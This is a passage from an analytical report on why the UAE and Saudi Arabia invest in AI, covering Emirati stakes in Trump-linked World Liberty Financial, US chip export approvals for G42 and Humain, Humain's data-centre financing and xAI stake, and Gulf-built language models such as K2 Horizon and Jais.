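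Another possible reason is that Emirati investors sent money to businesses linked to President Trump's family. The dates alone are not enough to distinguish this explanation from the others.

| Date | Emirati action | American decision |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Agreement to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial | – |
| March 2025 | $1.4 trillion investment pledge | – |
| May 2025 | MGX's Binance investment, using World Liberty's currency, weeks earlier | AI agreement with the UAE |
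| November 2025 | – | Up to 35,000 chips for G42 |
| From February 2026 | Help in the war against Iran | – |
| July 2026 | – | UAE joins A:5; G42 can buy chips without a licence |

### World Liberty Financial and Binance

World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family and partners started in 2024. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's second inauguration, the Abu Dhabi investment vehicle Aryam Investment 1 agreed to buy 49 per cent of it for $500 million. Sheikh Tahnoon backs Aryam, and Eric Trump signed for World Liberty, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Asked if Foreign Investors Are Buying Influence*.

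Trump family entities received $187 million of the first $250 million, the newspaper reported. At least $31 million went to entities linked to the family of Steve Witkoff, a co-founder of World Liberty who became Trump's Middle East envoy. World Liberty later confirmed the transaction, according to IBTimes UK's *'Every President Has Had This Problem'*. Trump's financial disclosure for 2025 included $263 million from the sale.

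ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX invested $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and paid in USD1, a stablecoin that World Liberty issues. Each unit of USD1 is supposed to stay worth one dollar. The issuer takes in dollars, hands out coins and can earn interest on the dollars until someone cashes the coins in. If World Liberty held $2 billion at 4 per cent interest, it would earn $80 million a year. MGX could therefore benefit World Liberty without giving it a gift or buying its shares.

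Democrats allege that the UAE was paying for favours (IANS, *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy*, 2026). In June 2026 Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee published a report listing American decisions, including access to chips, that benefited the UAE after it invested in the Trump family's business. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business*, the staff did not establish that anyone had exchanged money for policy.

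World Liberty says any claim of a link between the Emirati stake and chip policy is "100% false". The White House denies a conflict of interest and says Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or World Liberty's executives. His answer does not rule out such conversations by other officials. Asked in November whether foreign investors thought they were buying influence, Trump said he did not know.

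Sheikh Tahnoon was seeking American chips for G42 when Aryam bought a large stake in World Liberty, which belonged to the incoming president's family. He could have had ordinary commercial reasons to invest. The purchase valued the company at about $1 billion, and Trump's disclosure included $525 million from sales of its digital tokens in 2025. But as a national security adviser, he would have understood how useful the purchase might be, even if nobody promised him anything.

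A stake in World Liberty was apparently not a condition for receiving chips, because Saudi Arabia's Humain received permission for as many as G42 in November 2025 with no known Saudi stake in the company. But Saudi Arabia had its own financial connection to the president's family. Tehran Times' *Trump family took billions from Arab monarchies* reports that PIF invested $2 billion with Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, in 2021. The Saudi case therefore does not show how Washington would have treated a Gulf state with no such connections.

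### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and from January will be able to subpoena documents. As of early December, they had renewed one inquiry and promised others. Senator Richard Blumenthal began investigating Trump-linked cryptocurrency businesses in May 2025. Two days after the midterms, he again asked World Liberty and other organisations for records and gave them until 4 January 2027.

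Robert Garcia, who is due to chair the House Oversight Committee, plans to investigate the Trump family's cryptocurrency dealings. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has called the Emirati purchase corrupt, is likely to chair the Senate Banking Committee. On 25 November another Democrat, James Walkinshaw, said subpoenas and sworn testimony could reveal more, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

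In October, a shareholder of Circle, a rival stablecoin issuer, filed a separate lawsuit on the company's behalf. The shareholder argues that both the World Liberty purchase and the Binance deal violated the US Constitution's limits on payments from foreign governments to American officials. Circle says it did not authorise the case, and no court has found the World Liberty purchase unlawful.

The inquiries could complicate G42's renewal even if they find no wrongdoing. If G42 applies in early March, Commerce Secretary Lutnick will have to decide while at least two committees are examining the Emirati deals. If he approves the renewal, he could be subpoenaed, and he might find the approval easier to defend if G42 had found an American buyer first.

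## Humain and the Public Investment Fund in Saudi Arabia

Humain, Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42, plans to have 3 GW of AI data centres by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. The 2030 target equals a fifth of the AI compute in the United States at the start of 2026. Humain wants to rent out computing power to companies and governments at home and abroad, so that the kingdom can export compute as it now exports oil.

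### Targets, contracts and working data centres

Humain has raised its data center targets faster than it has built data centers. In September 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) gave the company's 2030 goal as 1.9 GW. By late October, according to EnterpriseAM, that goal was 3 GW, and Humain was also aiming for 1.7 GW in 2027.

In the table, "target" means capacity that Humain hopes to have, "framework" means an agreement that leaves important terms open, and "contract" means an agreement that commits a builder to a particular job.

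| Project | Capacity | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's long-term goal | over 6 GW | Target | 2034 |
| Humain's main goal | 3 GW | Target | 2030 |
| Humain's near-term goal | 1.7 GW | Target | 2027 |
| Joint programme with Center3 | 1 GW | Target | – |
| xAI data centre | 500 MW or more | Framework | – |
| Nvidia systems | up to 84 MW | Framework | From late 2026 |
| Nebius's space at Oxagon | up to 50 MW | Framework | From late 2027 |
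| Al Moammar building work | 250 MW | Contract | Began October 2026 |
| First part of the Oxagon campus | 100 MW | Contract | From late 2027 |
| First Center3 site in Riyadh | 16.2 MW | Contract | Early 2028 |
| All Saudi data centres, any owner | 467 MW | Operating | Early 2026 |

The rows overlap, so their figures cannot be added up. Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out AI computing power, would take half of the first 100 MW at Oxagon, and the Nvidia systems will go into buildings that may appear elsewhere in the table. The 467 MW is an official figure for the whole country, up from 68 MW in 2021. Humain does not appear to have published how much capacity it is running itself.

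If the three building contracts are separate, they total about 366 MW, or 22 per cent of the 2027 target and 12 per cent of the 2030 target. Humain will almost certainly miss the 2027 target unless it counts unbuilt capacity. Its other projects are at an earlier stage. A 100 MW centre in Riyadh was still out to tender in October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain chose a contractor in September for the infrastructure of a 6 GW campus. The appointment is on an "early contractor involvement" basis, which usually means that the builder joins before the design is finished. Lack of land is probably not the problem, since Humain has 211 plots around the kingdom, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain’s buildout picks up an Egyptian-Indian crew* (2026).

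The Nvidia agreement is hard to classify. EnterpriseAM describes it as a larger chip order, but EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) notes that Humain presented 84 MW as a maximum and gave no contract value. The first 14 MW, about 6,000 Blackwell chips, is for Humain's own cloud service. Another 70 MW of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, is due from mid-2027. An unnamed American customer is to get 50 MW of that, which would leave Humain 34 of the 84 MW for everyone else.

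Even the full 84 MW is less than 3 per cent of the 2030 target. The 35,000 chips that Washington approved in November 2025 would use about 100 MW at Just Security's ratio, so Humain and its tenants will need permission for many more chips to reach the target.

### Who is paying

Aramco paid about $2.6 billion in cash for its 49 per cent of Humain and also contributed AI, computing and digital assets. It expects to use Humain's services in its own oil and gas operations, so Humain gained a large customer as well as a shareholder. The deal closed a year after Aramco and PIF signed a non-binding outline in October 2025.

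A week later, Humain signed for loans of up to $667 million from the National Infrastructure Fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). About $293 million is for chips to fill roughly 25 MW, and $373 million is for substations and grid connections for up to 1 GW. These are the first firm loans from a January framework that offered non-binding terms for up to $1.2 billion and 250 MW, according to Verdict's *HUMAIN takes minority stake in xAI with $3bn investment*.

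The loans work out at about $0.4 million per megawatt for the grid and almost $12 million per megawatt for chips, roughly thirty times as much. Humain can therefore connect sites for a very large programme and put off most of the spending until it knows whether there is demand for the machines.

Buildings cost nearly as much as chips. The Riyadh tender has an estimated price of $1 billion for 100 MW, and Humain's contract with Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi technology company, is worth 8.8 billion riyals ($2.3 billion) for 250 MW. The smaller Center3 site in Riyadh costs slightly more per megawatt. At about $10 million per megawatt for buildings and $12 million for chips, 3 GW would cost roughly $66 billion, though the chips could cost more if the loan covers only part of their price. At the $30 billion that Reuters reported for the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, 3 GW would cost $90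 billion.

Aramco's cash and the new loans together cover about 5 per cent of the lower estimate. PIF has supplied most of Humain's money since the company's launch, but wants Humain to rely on it less. So far the replacement money has also come largely from the state, so it relieves PIF's budget more than the kingdom's. Aramco is the state oil company, and the minister of economy and planning chairs the National Infrastructure Fund.

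Humain is seeking the rest of its funding elsewhere. It hopes to raise an initial $2.5 billion from local and foreign investors for a data-centre fund, which still needs regulatory approval. A separate fund would pay for chips. Amin said in October 2025 that he aimed to list the company in both Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. He has since begun assembling a team to prepare for a listing, but Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) reports that Humain has not announced a definite date or size.

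Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that a listing would lower Humain's borrowing costs, because audited accounts would give lenders a public record to judge. He added that investors in 2029 would be buying into a company with most of its construction spending still to come.

### Tenants first, then loans

Humain plans to cover the remaining cost by signing up customers before it builds, then using their contracts to attract lenders and investors. Property developers often finance office towers this way.

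Suppose a 100 MW building costs $1 billion and a tenant signs a 15-year lease that brings in $150 million a year after running costs. A bank lends $700 million at 7 per cent interest, which Humain repays at about $77 million a year. The rent covers the repayments almost twice over, and Humain needs only $300 million of its own money. With $3 billion it could put up ten such buildings instead of three.

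This works only if the contract is binding and the tenant can pay. Nebius has signed a preliminary framework, so a cautious bank would probably wait for the final contract. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* says that Nebius is expected to install its own Nvidia-powered equipment at Oxagon, the industrial district of Neom. If Nebius pays for that equipment, Humain and its partner, DataVolt, avoid more than half of the cost of a complete data centre, but they earn only a landlord's rent. Humain may keep only part of that rent, because DataVolt will own and operate the site.

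Waiting for tenants is hard to reconcile with a belief that AI computing power will settle the world's balance of power within a few years. A government that believed this would want to build as early as possible, with or without customers, and to keep some of the machines. Humain is instead promising the machines to other companies, including the American customer that is due to get most of the Nvidia systems.

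Long leases also depend on the world staying fairly normal. In the example, the bank gets its last payment 15 years after the building opens, in the early 2040s. If an American company or government gained power over everyone else in 2032, a claim on the rent would be no easier to enforce than a claim on the winner's profits.

Lack of money could produce the same behaviour. A ruler who expected the winner in AI to gain a decisive advantage, but who could not afford 3 GW of capacity, might let tenants and banks pay for it and hope that whichever American company won would favour its host. He would then care a great deal about who the tenants were. xAI would be a useful tenant, but Nebius mainly provides computing power to other companies. Humain's interest in Nebius is easier to explain by the rent and the hope that other customers will follow.

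### The stake in xAI

Humain's only known investment in a frontier developer is a $3 billion purchase of xAI shares. It made up 15 per cent of the $20 billion Series E round that xAI announced in January 2026. Humain disclosed the investment on 18 February, about two weeks after SpaceX announced it was buying xAI, and said its holding had been converted into SpaceX shares (HUMAIN, 2026).

Humain called itself "a significant minority shareholder" in xAI but did not disclose the exact size or terms of its stake, according to Minfin's *Саудівська компанія Humain вклала $3 млрд у xAI Ілона Маска* (2026). Kingdom Holding, the listed company of the Saudi billionaire Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, valued its own SpaceX shares at $4.47 billion at the end of March, based on a value of $1.25 trillion for all of SpaceX, according to Darasha's *Saudi Kingdom Holding updates valuation of SpaceX stake*. At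 that company valuation, Humain received roughly 0.24 per cent of SpaceX if the merger valued its xAI shares at the $3 billion it had just paid for them.

SpaceX closed its first day of trading in June at $160.95 a share, which made Kingdom's holding worth $6.8 billion, according to Mint's *SpaceX surged 19% on stock market debut*. The same rise would have taken Humain's stake to about $4.6 billion, a paper gain of $1.6 billion in a few months.

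That is a large sum for Humain. Aramco's $2.6 billion in cash for a 49 per cent stake implies a value of $5.3 billion for the whole company. The true figure is higher because Aramco also contributed assets, whose value is not public. Even so, SpaceX shares held for a few months may account for a large part of Humain's value, which also includes a data-centre business that is supposed to reach 6 GW.

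PIF also has a smaller, indirect interest in SpaceX through its stake in Kingdom Holding. Some of Kingdom's SpaceX stake probably began as shares in Twitter. Prince Alwaleed kept his Twitter shares when Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. xAI took over Twitter, by then called X, in 2025, and SpaceX took over xAI a year later. Saudi investors therefore own part of an AI developer partly because of an earlier investment in a social network, so a list of shareholdings is limited evidence of what investors intended.

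The $3 billion purchase was more deliberate and was connected to the planned data centre. In November 2025, Humain and xAI had agreed to develop more than 500 MW together and to make xAI's Grok models available in Saudi Arabia. Jensen Huang credited Nvidia's relationship with Musk for bringing the project to the kingdom, according to Observer. Humain later said its investment "builds on" the partnership. Neither company has said one deal was a condition of the other.

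Humain and xAI probably had at least an understanding. "We don't do passive investments," Amin has said. He is planning a venture capital fund of $10 billion or more, and says Humain will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or employ people in the country. If xAI rents the 500 MW site, some of Humain's $3 billion could return as rent.

But Humain paid before it had a working data centre, and it lost some bargaining power once xAI had the money. A year after the agreement, the partners do not appear to have announced an opening date. SpaceX already rents computing power to Anthropic, so it might fill a Saudi site with other companies' work, or it might equally decide that it has enough machines at home.

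### PIF's budget and the trillion-dollar pledge

PIF had more than $900 billion in assets at the end of 2025 and made a profit of $17 billion that year, according to Arab News' *Public Investment Fund revenue rises 9% to $120bn* (2026). Many of those assets are companies and construction projects that it could not sell quickly. PIF plans capital spending of $70 billion a year after 2025, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *صندوق الاستثمارات العامة السعودي يحدّث استراتيجيته حتى 2030*. If PIF had to pay the whole $66 billion for Humain's 3 GW over four years, the annual cost would be almost a quarter of that budget and nearly equal to PIF's 2025 profit.

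Saudi finances were already tightening before the war with Iran. In the months before it, officials had ordered sweeping reviews of large projects and were starting to favour those that might attract foreign investors, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi Wealth Fund Sets New Strategy to Build Global Champions*. Iranian strikes then disrupted the kingdom's oil and gas exports. PIF's 2026–2030 strategy puts more emphasis on returns and private capital, and less on PIF funding everything itself.

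Although AI is not one of the strategy's six priority areas, Al-Rumayyan, PIF's governor, said at the launch that the fund was delaying parts of Neom so that it could concentrate on AI, the 2030 World Expo and the 2034 football World Cup. The government evidently considers AI, like these two events, important enough to protect when money is short.

PIF's other purchases also support the view that it is betting on access rather than dominance. In March 2026 its games company, Savvy, agreed to buy the mobile-game maker Moonton from ByteDance at a valuation of $6 billion, twice what Humain had invested in xAI. A fund preparing for someone to win absolute power through AI would be unlikely to spend twice as much on mobile games, unless it thought a larger stake in xAI was unavailable or pointless.

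Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman also raised Saudi Arabia's pledge to the United States from $600 billion to $1 trillion during his visit to Washington in November 2025, the same week that the Commerce Department approved chips for Humain. Even spread over ten years, that would be $100 billion a year, more than PIF's entire planned capital spending, most of which is supposed to develop the Saudi economy. Al-Rumayyan has said that PIF will keep investing abroad, but the total looks out of reach unless it includes private companies' investments or purchases of American goods.

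Humain's $3 billion investment in xAI is 0.3 per cent of the Saudi pledge. A pledge this large makes most sense as a gesture to the American president, who can announce the full amount now while the Saudis decide later how much to spend. The pledge is some evidence that Riyadh wants American protection and goodwill, but almost no evidence of what it expects from AI.

### Compute at home or shares abroad

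Abu Dhabi is building data centres on an even larger scale than Humain has under contract, so it differs from Saudi Arabia mainly in what it buys abroad. Abu Dhabi's MGX has shares in three rival American developers, while Humain has shares in only one of them. Humain's planned venture fund will favour companies that bring business to Saudi Arabia, whereas MGX has clients who mainly want a return.

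Saudi Arabia's portfolio is this narrow partly because Anthropic turned down its money in 2024. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so PIF can now buy them on the open market. If the fund still owns none in a year or two, it will be harder to argue that the kingdom is trying to own a piece of every possible winner.

The two approaches would also fail in different ways. If investors lost interest in AI, the shares MGX holds would lose value at once, but it would owe nothing more on them. Humain could be left with half-empty buildings and loans to repay, though its tenants' contracts would protect it for a while if the tenants survived. If Washington blocked chip exports, MGX would keep its shares, while Humain would have few chips to put in its new data centers. If one American company gained a decisive lead in AI and chose to share the gains, MGX would probably collect far more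 than Humain, which would mainly receive rent.

Both countries still want to stay close to American technology. Soliman told Hancock that Humain was seeking outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement with Washington like G42's. But while G42 was discussing an American majority shareholder, Humain sold nearly half of itself to Aramco, and so far the Saudi state controls both of Humain's owners.

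## Language models built in the Gulf

Abu Dhabi funds three families of language models and Saudi Arabia funds one. This is some evidence against the view that the Gulf states are buying access, since a government content to use American AI might not train its own. The strength of this evidence depends on the models' size and quality, and on what their makers want them for.

### Four families of models

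Developers measure a model's size in parameters, which are mostly its weights, and its training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token.

The most ambitious model family is K2, from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) at Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). *K2-Think* (2025) describes a reasoning system based on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In December 2025, IFM published a 70-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch. According to *K2-V2* (2025), the training used about 15 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A month later, the university rebuilt its reasoning system on this model and called the result "fully sovereign" (MBZUAI, 2026).

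K2 Horizon, a set of six models, followed in September 2026. The smallest is for watches and glasses and the largest is for demanding business work, according to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026). The largest has 375 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for each token, so training and running it takes much less computation than its size suggests. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that four of the six models share a training corpus of 22 trillion tokens. If the largest is one of the four and was trained on the whole corpus once, training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, half as many as training K2-V2.

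Jais is a family of Arabic and English models from MBZUAI, G42's subsidiary Inception and the American chip company Cerebras. Falcon comes from Abu Dhabi's government-owned Technology Innovation Institute (TII). In 2023 TII released a Falcon model with 180 billion parameters, but its newest language model, Falcon-Emirati, has 7 billion. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, now part of Humain, began with versions based on Meta's Llama 2. In August 2025 Humain launched a chat app that ran on a 34-billion-parameter version of ALLaM.

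| Model | Date | Parameters | Starting point | Main purpose | Estimated training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon | September 2026 | 0.9 to 375 billion | From scratch | General use and open research | about 3 × 10²⁴ for the largest, if it used the shared corpus |
| Jais 2 | Report of August 2026 | 8 and 70 billion | From scratch | Arabic | about 9 × 10²³ for the larger |
| Falcon-Emirati | October 2026 | 7 billion | TII's own Falcon-H1-Arabic | Emirati dialect | – |
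| ALLaM | August 2025 | 34 billion | Llama 2 for early versions | Arabic | – |

These projects used little computing power compared with what Abu Dhabi can now buy. If G42 has received all 35,000 GB300 chips from its first approval, and each does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second (about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum), together they could repeat all of K2-V2's training in about two days.

### The gap to the frontier

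Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, combines tests of reasoning, coding and other work into an Intelligence Index. Its page *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives the largest K2 Horizon model 31 points, against a median of 18 for comparable models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index in late September with 58.

K2 Horizon scored 47 when it came out on 3 September, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). Its score later dropped to 31, probably because Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index four days after the launch. The launch score is therefore best compared with others from that summer. By August, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, an open Chinese model less than a tenth the size of K2 Horizon, had scored 52 (Willison,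 2026), five points more than K2 Horizon at launch.

Gaining 30 points on a predecessor is still impressive, but much of the improvement came from methods that others had already published. IFM copied the basic dimensions of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and based the internal design of the two largest on work by DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Adopting published methods is a sensible way to close a gap, but it gives little help in overtaking the developers who created them.

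IFM also has a more modest target than matching the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. WAM reports that IFM designed its largest model to compete with leading open-weight models. Eric Xing, the institute's founder, told Reuters that he wanted to set a standard for open releases by publishing the data and methods alongside the weights (CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*). A day after the launch, IFM had not yet published the training data, according to KIberblick's *K2 Horizon* (2026).

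K2's openness is only modest evidence that Abu Dhabi does not aim to dominate AI in the long term. A government with that aim would have little reason to publish methods its rivals could copy, but Abu Dhabi loses little by giving away a model that trails the leaders. IFM's decision about whether to publish something OpenAI wanted to copy would be stronger evidence.

### Arabic and local use

The simplest reason to build these models is that foreign ones may handle Arabic badly. Over 400 million people speak it as a first language, yet it makes up roughly 0.6 per cent of the training data in leading models, according to Bilal Baloch (Atlantic Council, 2026). Spoken Arabic also varies widely by region. "How are you?", said to a man, is *izzayak* in Cairo and *shlōnak* in the Gulf, so a government helpline in Abu Dhabi that can process only formal Arabic would confuse many callers.

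*Jais 2* (2026) describes how its developers assembled 624 billion tokens of Arabic, covering 17 dialects, and had experts review religious texts by hand. Arabic made up 28 per cent of the main training mix. The developers also trained the model to discuss poetry, cooking and the interpretation of dreams, which seems an unlikely priority for a country seeking world power.

In one experiment, the team trained 12 small models on three collections of English web text, then tested them in Arabic and English. They judged one collection best for English and another best for Arabic, and chose the latter because Arabic was their main goal.

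TII's latest models are also designed for local use. Falcon-Emirati scored 84.83 per cent on a test of Emirati expressions, heritage and poetry, ahead of every other open-source model in TII's comparison, according to Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages*. The comparison did not include closed models, so it does not show that an Emirati ministry would do worse with ChatGPT. TII also released a speech-to-text model and a model that extracts text from Arabic documents. A clinic could use the first to transcribe consultations in dialect, and a land registry could use the second to make old deeds searchable.

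K2 is harder to explain as an effort to build Arabic models. Its developers designed its tokenizer, which splits text into units the model can process, to work well in Arabic, but the Arabic collection they took from Jais made up only about 2 per cent of K2-V2's main training data. The K2 models are mostly general-purpose and work mainly in English, so Abu Dhabi must be getting some other benefit from them.

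### People who can judge a model

It gets experienced staff, among other things. Large training runs go wrong in ways that are hard to learn from a textbook. About 464,000 steps into K2-V2's training, for example, its error rate suddenly jumped. The team had written software to spot such jumps, return to the last good saved copy and restart the job. They had also learned that brief jumps often corrected themselves, so restarting every time would waste money.

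Employing people who have built language models makes a government a better customer. Suppose a ministry wants software to summarise court rulings, and two American companies each claim to have the best model. Staff with this experience can collect 500 rulings, ask judges to write reference summaries and check which product's summaries contain fewer invented facts. They might also find that a cheap open model works well enough after some extra training. A ministry without such staff has to rely more on the companies' claims.

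The UAE needs more AI specialists. It pays salaries that compete with Silicon Valley's, but a Stanford index ranks it twenty-second of 24 countries for its concentration of AI talent, according to *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), a report supported by Google. Ray, Pan and Brens warn that the country relies heavily on foreign workers, who might leave if demand for their skills rises elsewhere. A university that trains frontier-style models gives researchers a reason to come and local students a place to learn.

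MBZUAI is also training 80,000 federal employees to use AI agents, a very large programme for a country of about 11 million people. It will mostly produce skilled users rather than model builders, which makes sense for a state that expects to do much of its work with foreign AI.

### A fallback if access is cut

The American order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to turn off two models showed why a foreign customer might want a model that nobody can switch off remotely. Faisal Al Bannai, who advises the UAE's president on technology, has spoken of the "real freedom" of being able to develop AI at home. IFM was founded in May 2025, the same month the UAE and the United States signed their AI agreement. So Abu Dhabi was paying for an alternative to American models from the start of the partnership, a year before the order.

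If American companies stopped serving the UAE, the country would face other problems before it ran short of computing power. IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, the instructions for running the largest model, spreads one copy across eight chips. A thousand of G42's chips could therefore run 125 copies, each answering many people at once. Ministries could still translate documents, answer routine letters, transcribe meetings and search their archives. Programmers would still have help, though they would have to correct it more often.

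Harder work would suffer immediately. An agency that had used the best American model to look for weaknesses in its computer networks would probably miss many of them with K2 Horizon. Even the much larger Chinese model Kimi K3 did far worse than the strongest closed models in the British and American hacking test. Long projects that an AI agent carries out unsupervised would also suffer, because a small rise in the error rate at each step compounds. An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right has a 37 per cent chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake, but the chance falls to about 5 per cent if it gets 97 per cent right.

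The fallback would then get worse with age. If 5 per cent of the chips failed each year and G42 could not replace them, 35,000 would shrink to about 27,000 after five years. The models would also lack information about new laws, medicines or software unless somebody kept training them. The Jais team has already done something similar, training its finished model on new Arabic documents mixed with some of the original data so that it would learn the new material without losing too much of the old. Abu Dhabi could use the same method to keep its models up to date, but the public services could not use the chips needed for training until it finished.

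Domestic models would decline most in comparison with everybody else's. A translation tool from 2026 would still translate in 2031, but a cyber-defence tool of the same age might be useless against attackers with newer models. Domestic models are therefore good insurance against an interruption of weeks or months but poor protection against permanent exclusion, especially if AI starts to improve itself quickly.

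Abu Dhabi could get most of this insurance without training a model, by saving copies of open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen and Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The makers of these models cannot withdraw saved copies, and for most purposes the models are better than K2 Horizon. The strongest argument for the domestic programme as insurance is that it maintains a team that could adapt such a model in an emergency. But some of that team might be unavailable, because IFM also has laboratories in Silicon Valley and Paris, and the US government could forbid the Californian staff to help.

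A domestic model also protects against losing access to Chinese models. Chinese companies might stop releasing their best models for free, or Washington might require G42 to avoid Chinese models as a condition of chip sales. K2 Think V2 removed this dependence by switching from Qwen to an Emirati base model, which may also have pleased American officials. It still depended on American hardware, since IFM trained K2-V2 on Nvidia's chips.

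### What a real attempt would look like

To compete at the frontier, Abu Dhabi would need to reserve a large group of chips for training over several months. If G42 used its 35,000 chips only for training for three months, at the rate assumed above, they could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 40 times what K2-V2 needed. The UAE may therefore already have enough chips to train a far larger model than any it has announced. It would also need computing capacity for experiments, because developers run many smaller tests before a training run of that size.

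Another sign would be high spending. Even a tenth of Leicht's $500 billion estimate for a new frontier developer would be far more than a university research programme spends. A third sign would be hiring whole teams from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, particularly people who had run those companies' largest training projects.

The launch announcements for K2 Horizon and Falcon-Emirati mention none of these things, and the models' makers don't talk as though they were preparing for them. In November 2026 TII's chief researcher, Hakim Hacid, praised the Falcon models for showing that a country can develop advanced AI without vast computing power (WAM's *UAE research innovations strengthen national AI capabilities* (2026)). *Falcon-H1R* (2026) similarly reports that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model can match models two to seven times its size. Efficient small models are useful to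 governments and phone makers, but a developer trying to lead the field would apply the same techniques to the largest model it could afford.

A secret attempt to build a leading model is possible, since G42 can buy chips without individual licences until April 2027 and does not have to disclose how it uses them, but it would be difficult to hide for long. The monitoring G42 has offered the US government is supposed to reveal unusually large training runs, and researchers tend to notice when colleagues move to Abu Dhabi. What the two governments have built so far is consistent with expecting to buy their best AI from others while wanting to be able to cope for a while if those sales stop.

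## Which explanation fits the five cases

Abu Dhabi and Riyadh both spend heavily to stay close to the companies that might build the best AI, and neither acts as if it expects to build it itself. Their reasons for spending so much are harder to determine. The table applies the six tests to the five cases, and the last row gives the explanation that best fits each case.

| Test | MGX's shares | Abu Dhabi campus | G42's chips | Humain and PIF | Gulf language models |
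|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than market terms? | No sign of it | Perhaps, since the UAE must match it with US investment | Yes: dropped Chinese suppliers, offered monitoring | Unclear: paid xAI before it had a tenant | Probably: free foreign models are often better |
| Money spread across rivals? | Three American developers, no known Chinese one | Several American cloud companies | American chipmakers only | Only xAI among frontier developers | – |
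| Ready to sell? | Has discussed it, but bought more of Anthropic | Hard to sell | In talks about a majority sale | Sold 49% to Aramco, hopes to list by 2029 | Gives many models away |
| Another supplier? | Also backs data centres for Mistral | No, agreed to cut AI ties with China | No | Huawei still works in the kingdom | The models are a partial fallback |
| Frontier model? | – | No, most capacity is for American companies | No sign, though it may have the chips | No | No |
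| Control or access? | Neither: small stakes, no known supply promise | Access | Undecided, leaning towards access | Control so far, with chips by licence | A little control at home |
| Best fit | Commercial prize | Diversification and protection | Protection | Diversification | Diversification |

### The answers that matter most

Most of these answers fit more than one explanation. MGX's purchases, for instance, can be explained as ordinary investments. It bought shares alongside ordinary funds, apparently at the same price, and it does not think only one of the three developers can succeed. According to Semafor's *The playbook Abu Dhabi’s MGX uses to get exclusive investment opportunities*, the firm thinks each has its own strength, with OpenAI ahead among consumers and Anthropic suited to businesses. These divisions would soon disappear if one company were about to take everything, but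 they would reassure an investor who expects several to prosper.

Even an owner who cared only about money might agree to G42's stranger-looking concessions over suppliers, monitoring and ownership, because a cloud company without chips has little to sell. After the July 2026 export rule, Talal Al Kaissi, the head of Core42, said the company would keep its security controls in place, The National reported. That was sensible because the company's exemption had only nine months left.

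Abu Dhabi's failure to secure guaranteed long-term access is more revealing. A government preparing for an American victory in AI would want a promise that still held afterward, such as a guaranteed supply of the best models, but no published agreement contains one. Emirati ministries have no fixed share of the campus's machines, MGX's announced investments include no right to models, and G42's exemption may end in April 2027.

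This is the best evidence in the five cases against the decisive-prize explanation, but it is not conclusive. Washington may have refused to give such a promise, or Emirati leaders may have thought it worthless because nobody could enforce it against a winner. They would then have to rely on American goodwill, which they would also seek if they were mainly worried about Iran. The two explanations predict much the same behaviour until somebody wins.

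The July rule makes protection look somewhat more likely. It followed the UAE's help in the war and covered military equipment and satellites as well as chips. A state concerned mostly with the end of the AI race might have asked for guaranteed access to models in return for that help.

Unlike G42, Saudi Arabia's Humain turned to the state oil company for a large shareholder, which suggests that Riyadh wants to own its AI industry even if its chips arrive more slowly. The comparison with G42 is imperfect because nobody appears to have offered Humain an exemption in exchange for giving up control.

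### Money spent and money promised

Gulf AI spending often sounds larger than it is because officials combine money already spent with money sitting in funds. Abu Dhabi's financial centre, for instance, reported more than $100 billion of AI capital in 2026. *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?* (Dina, 2026) pointed out that the centre's release described the money both as held there and as deployed, and that half of it was in one fund.

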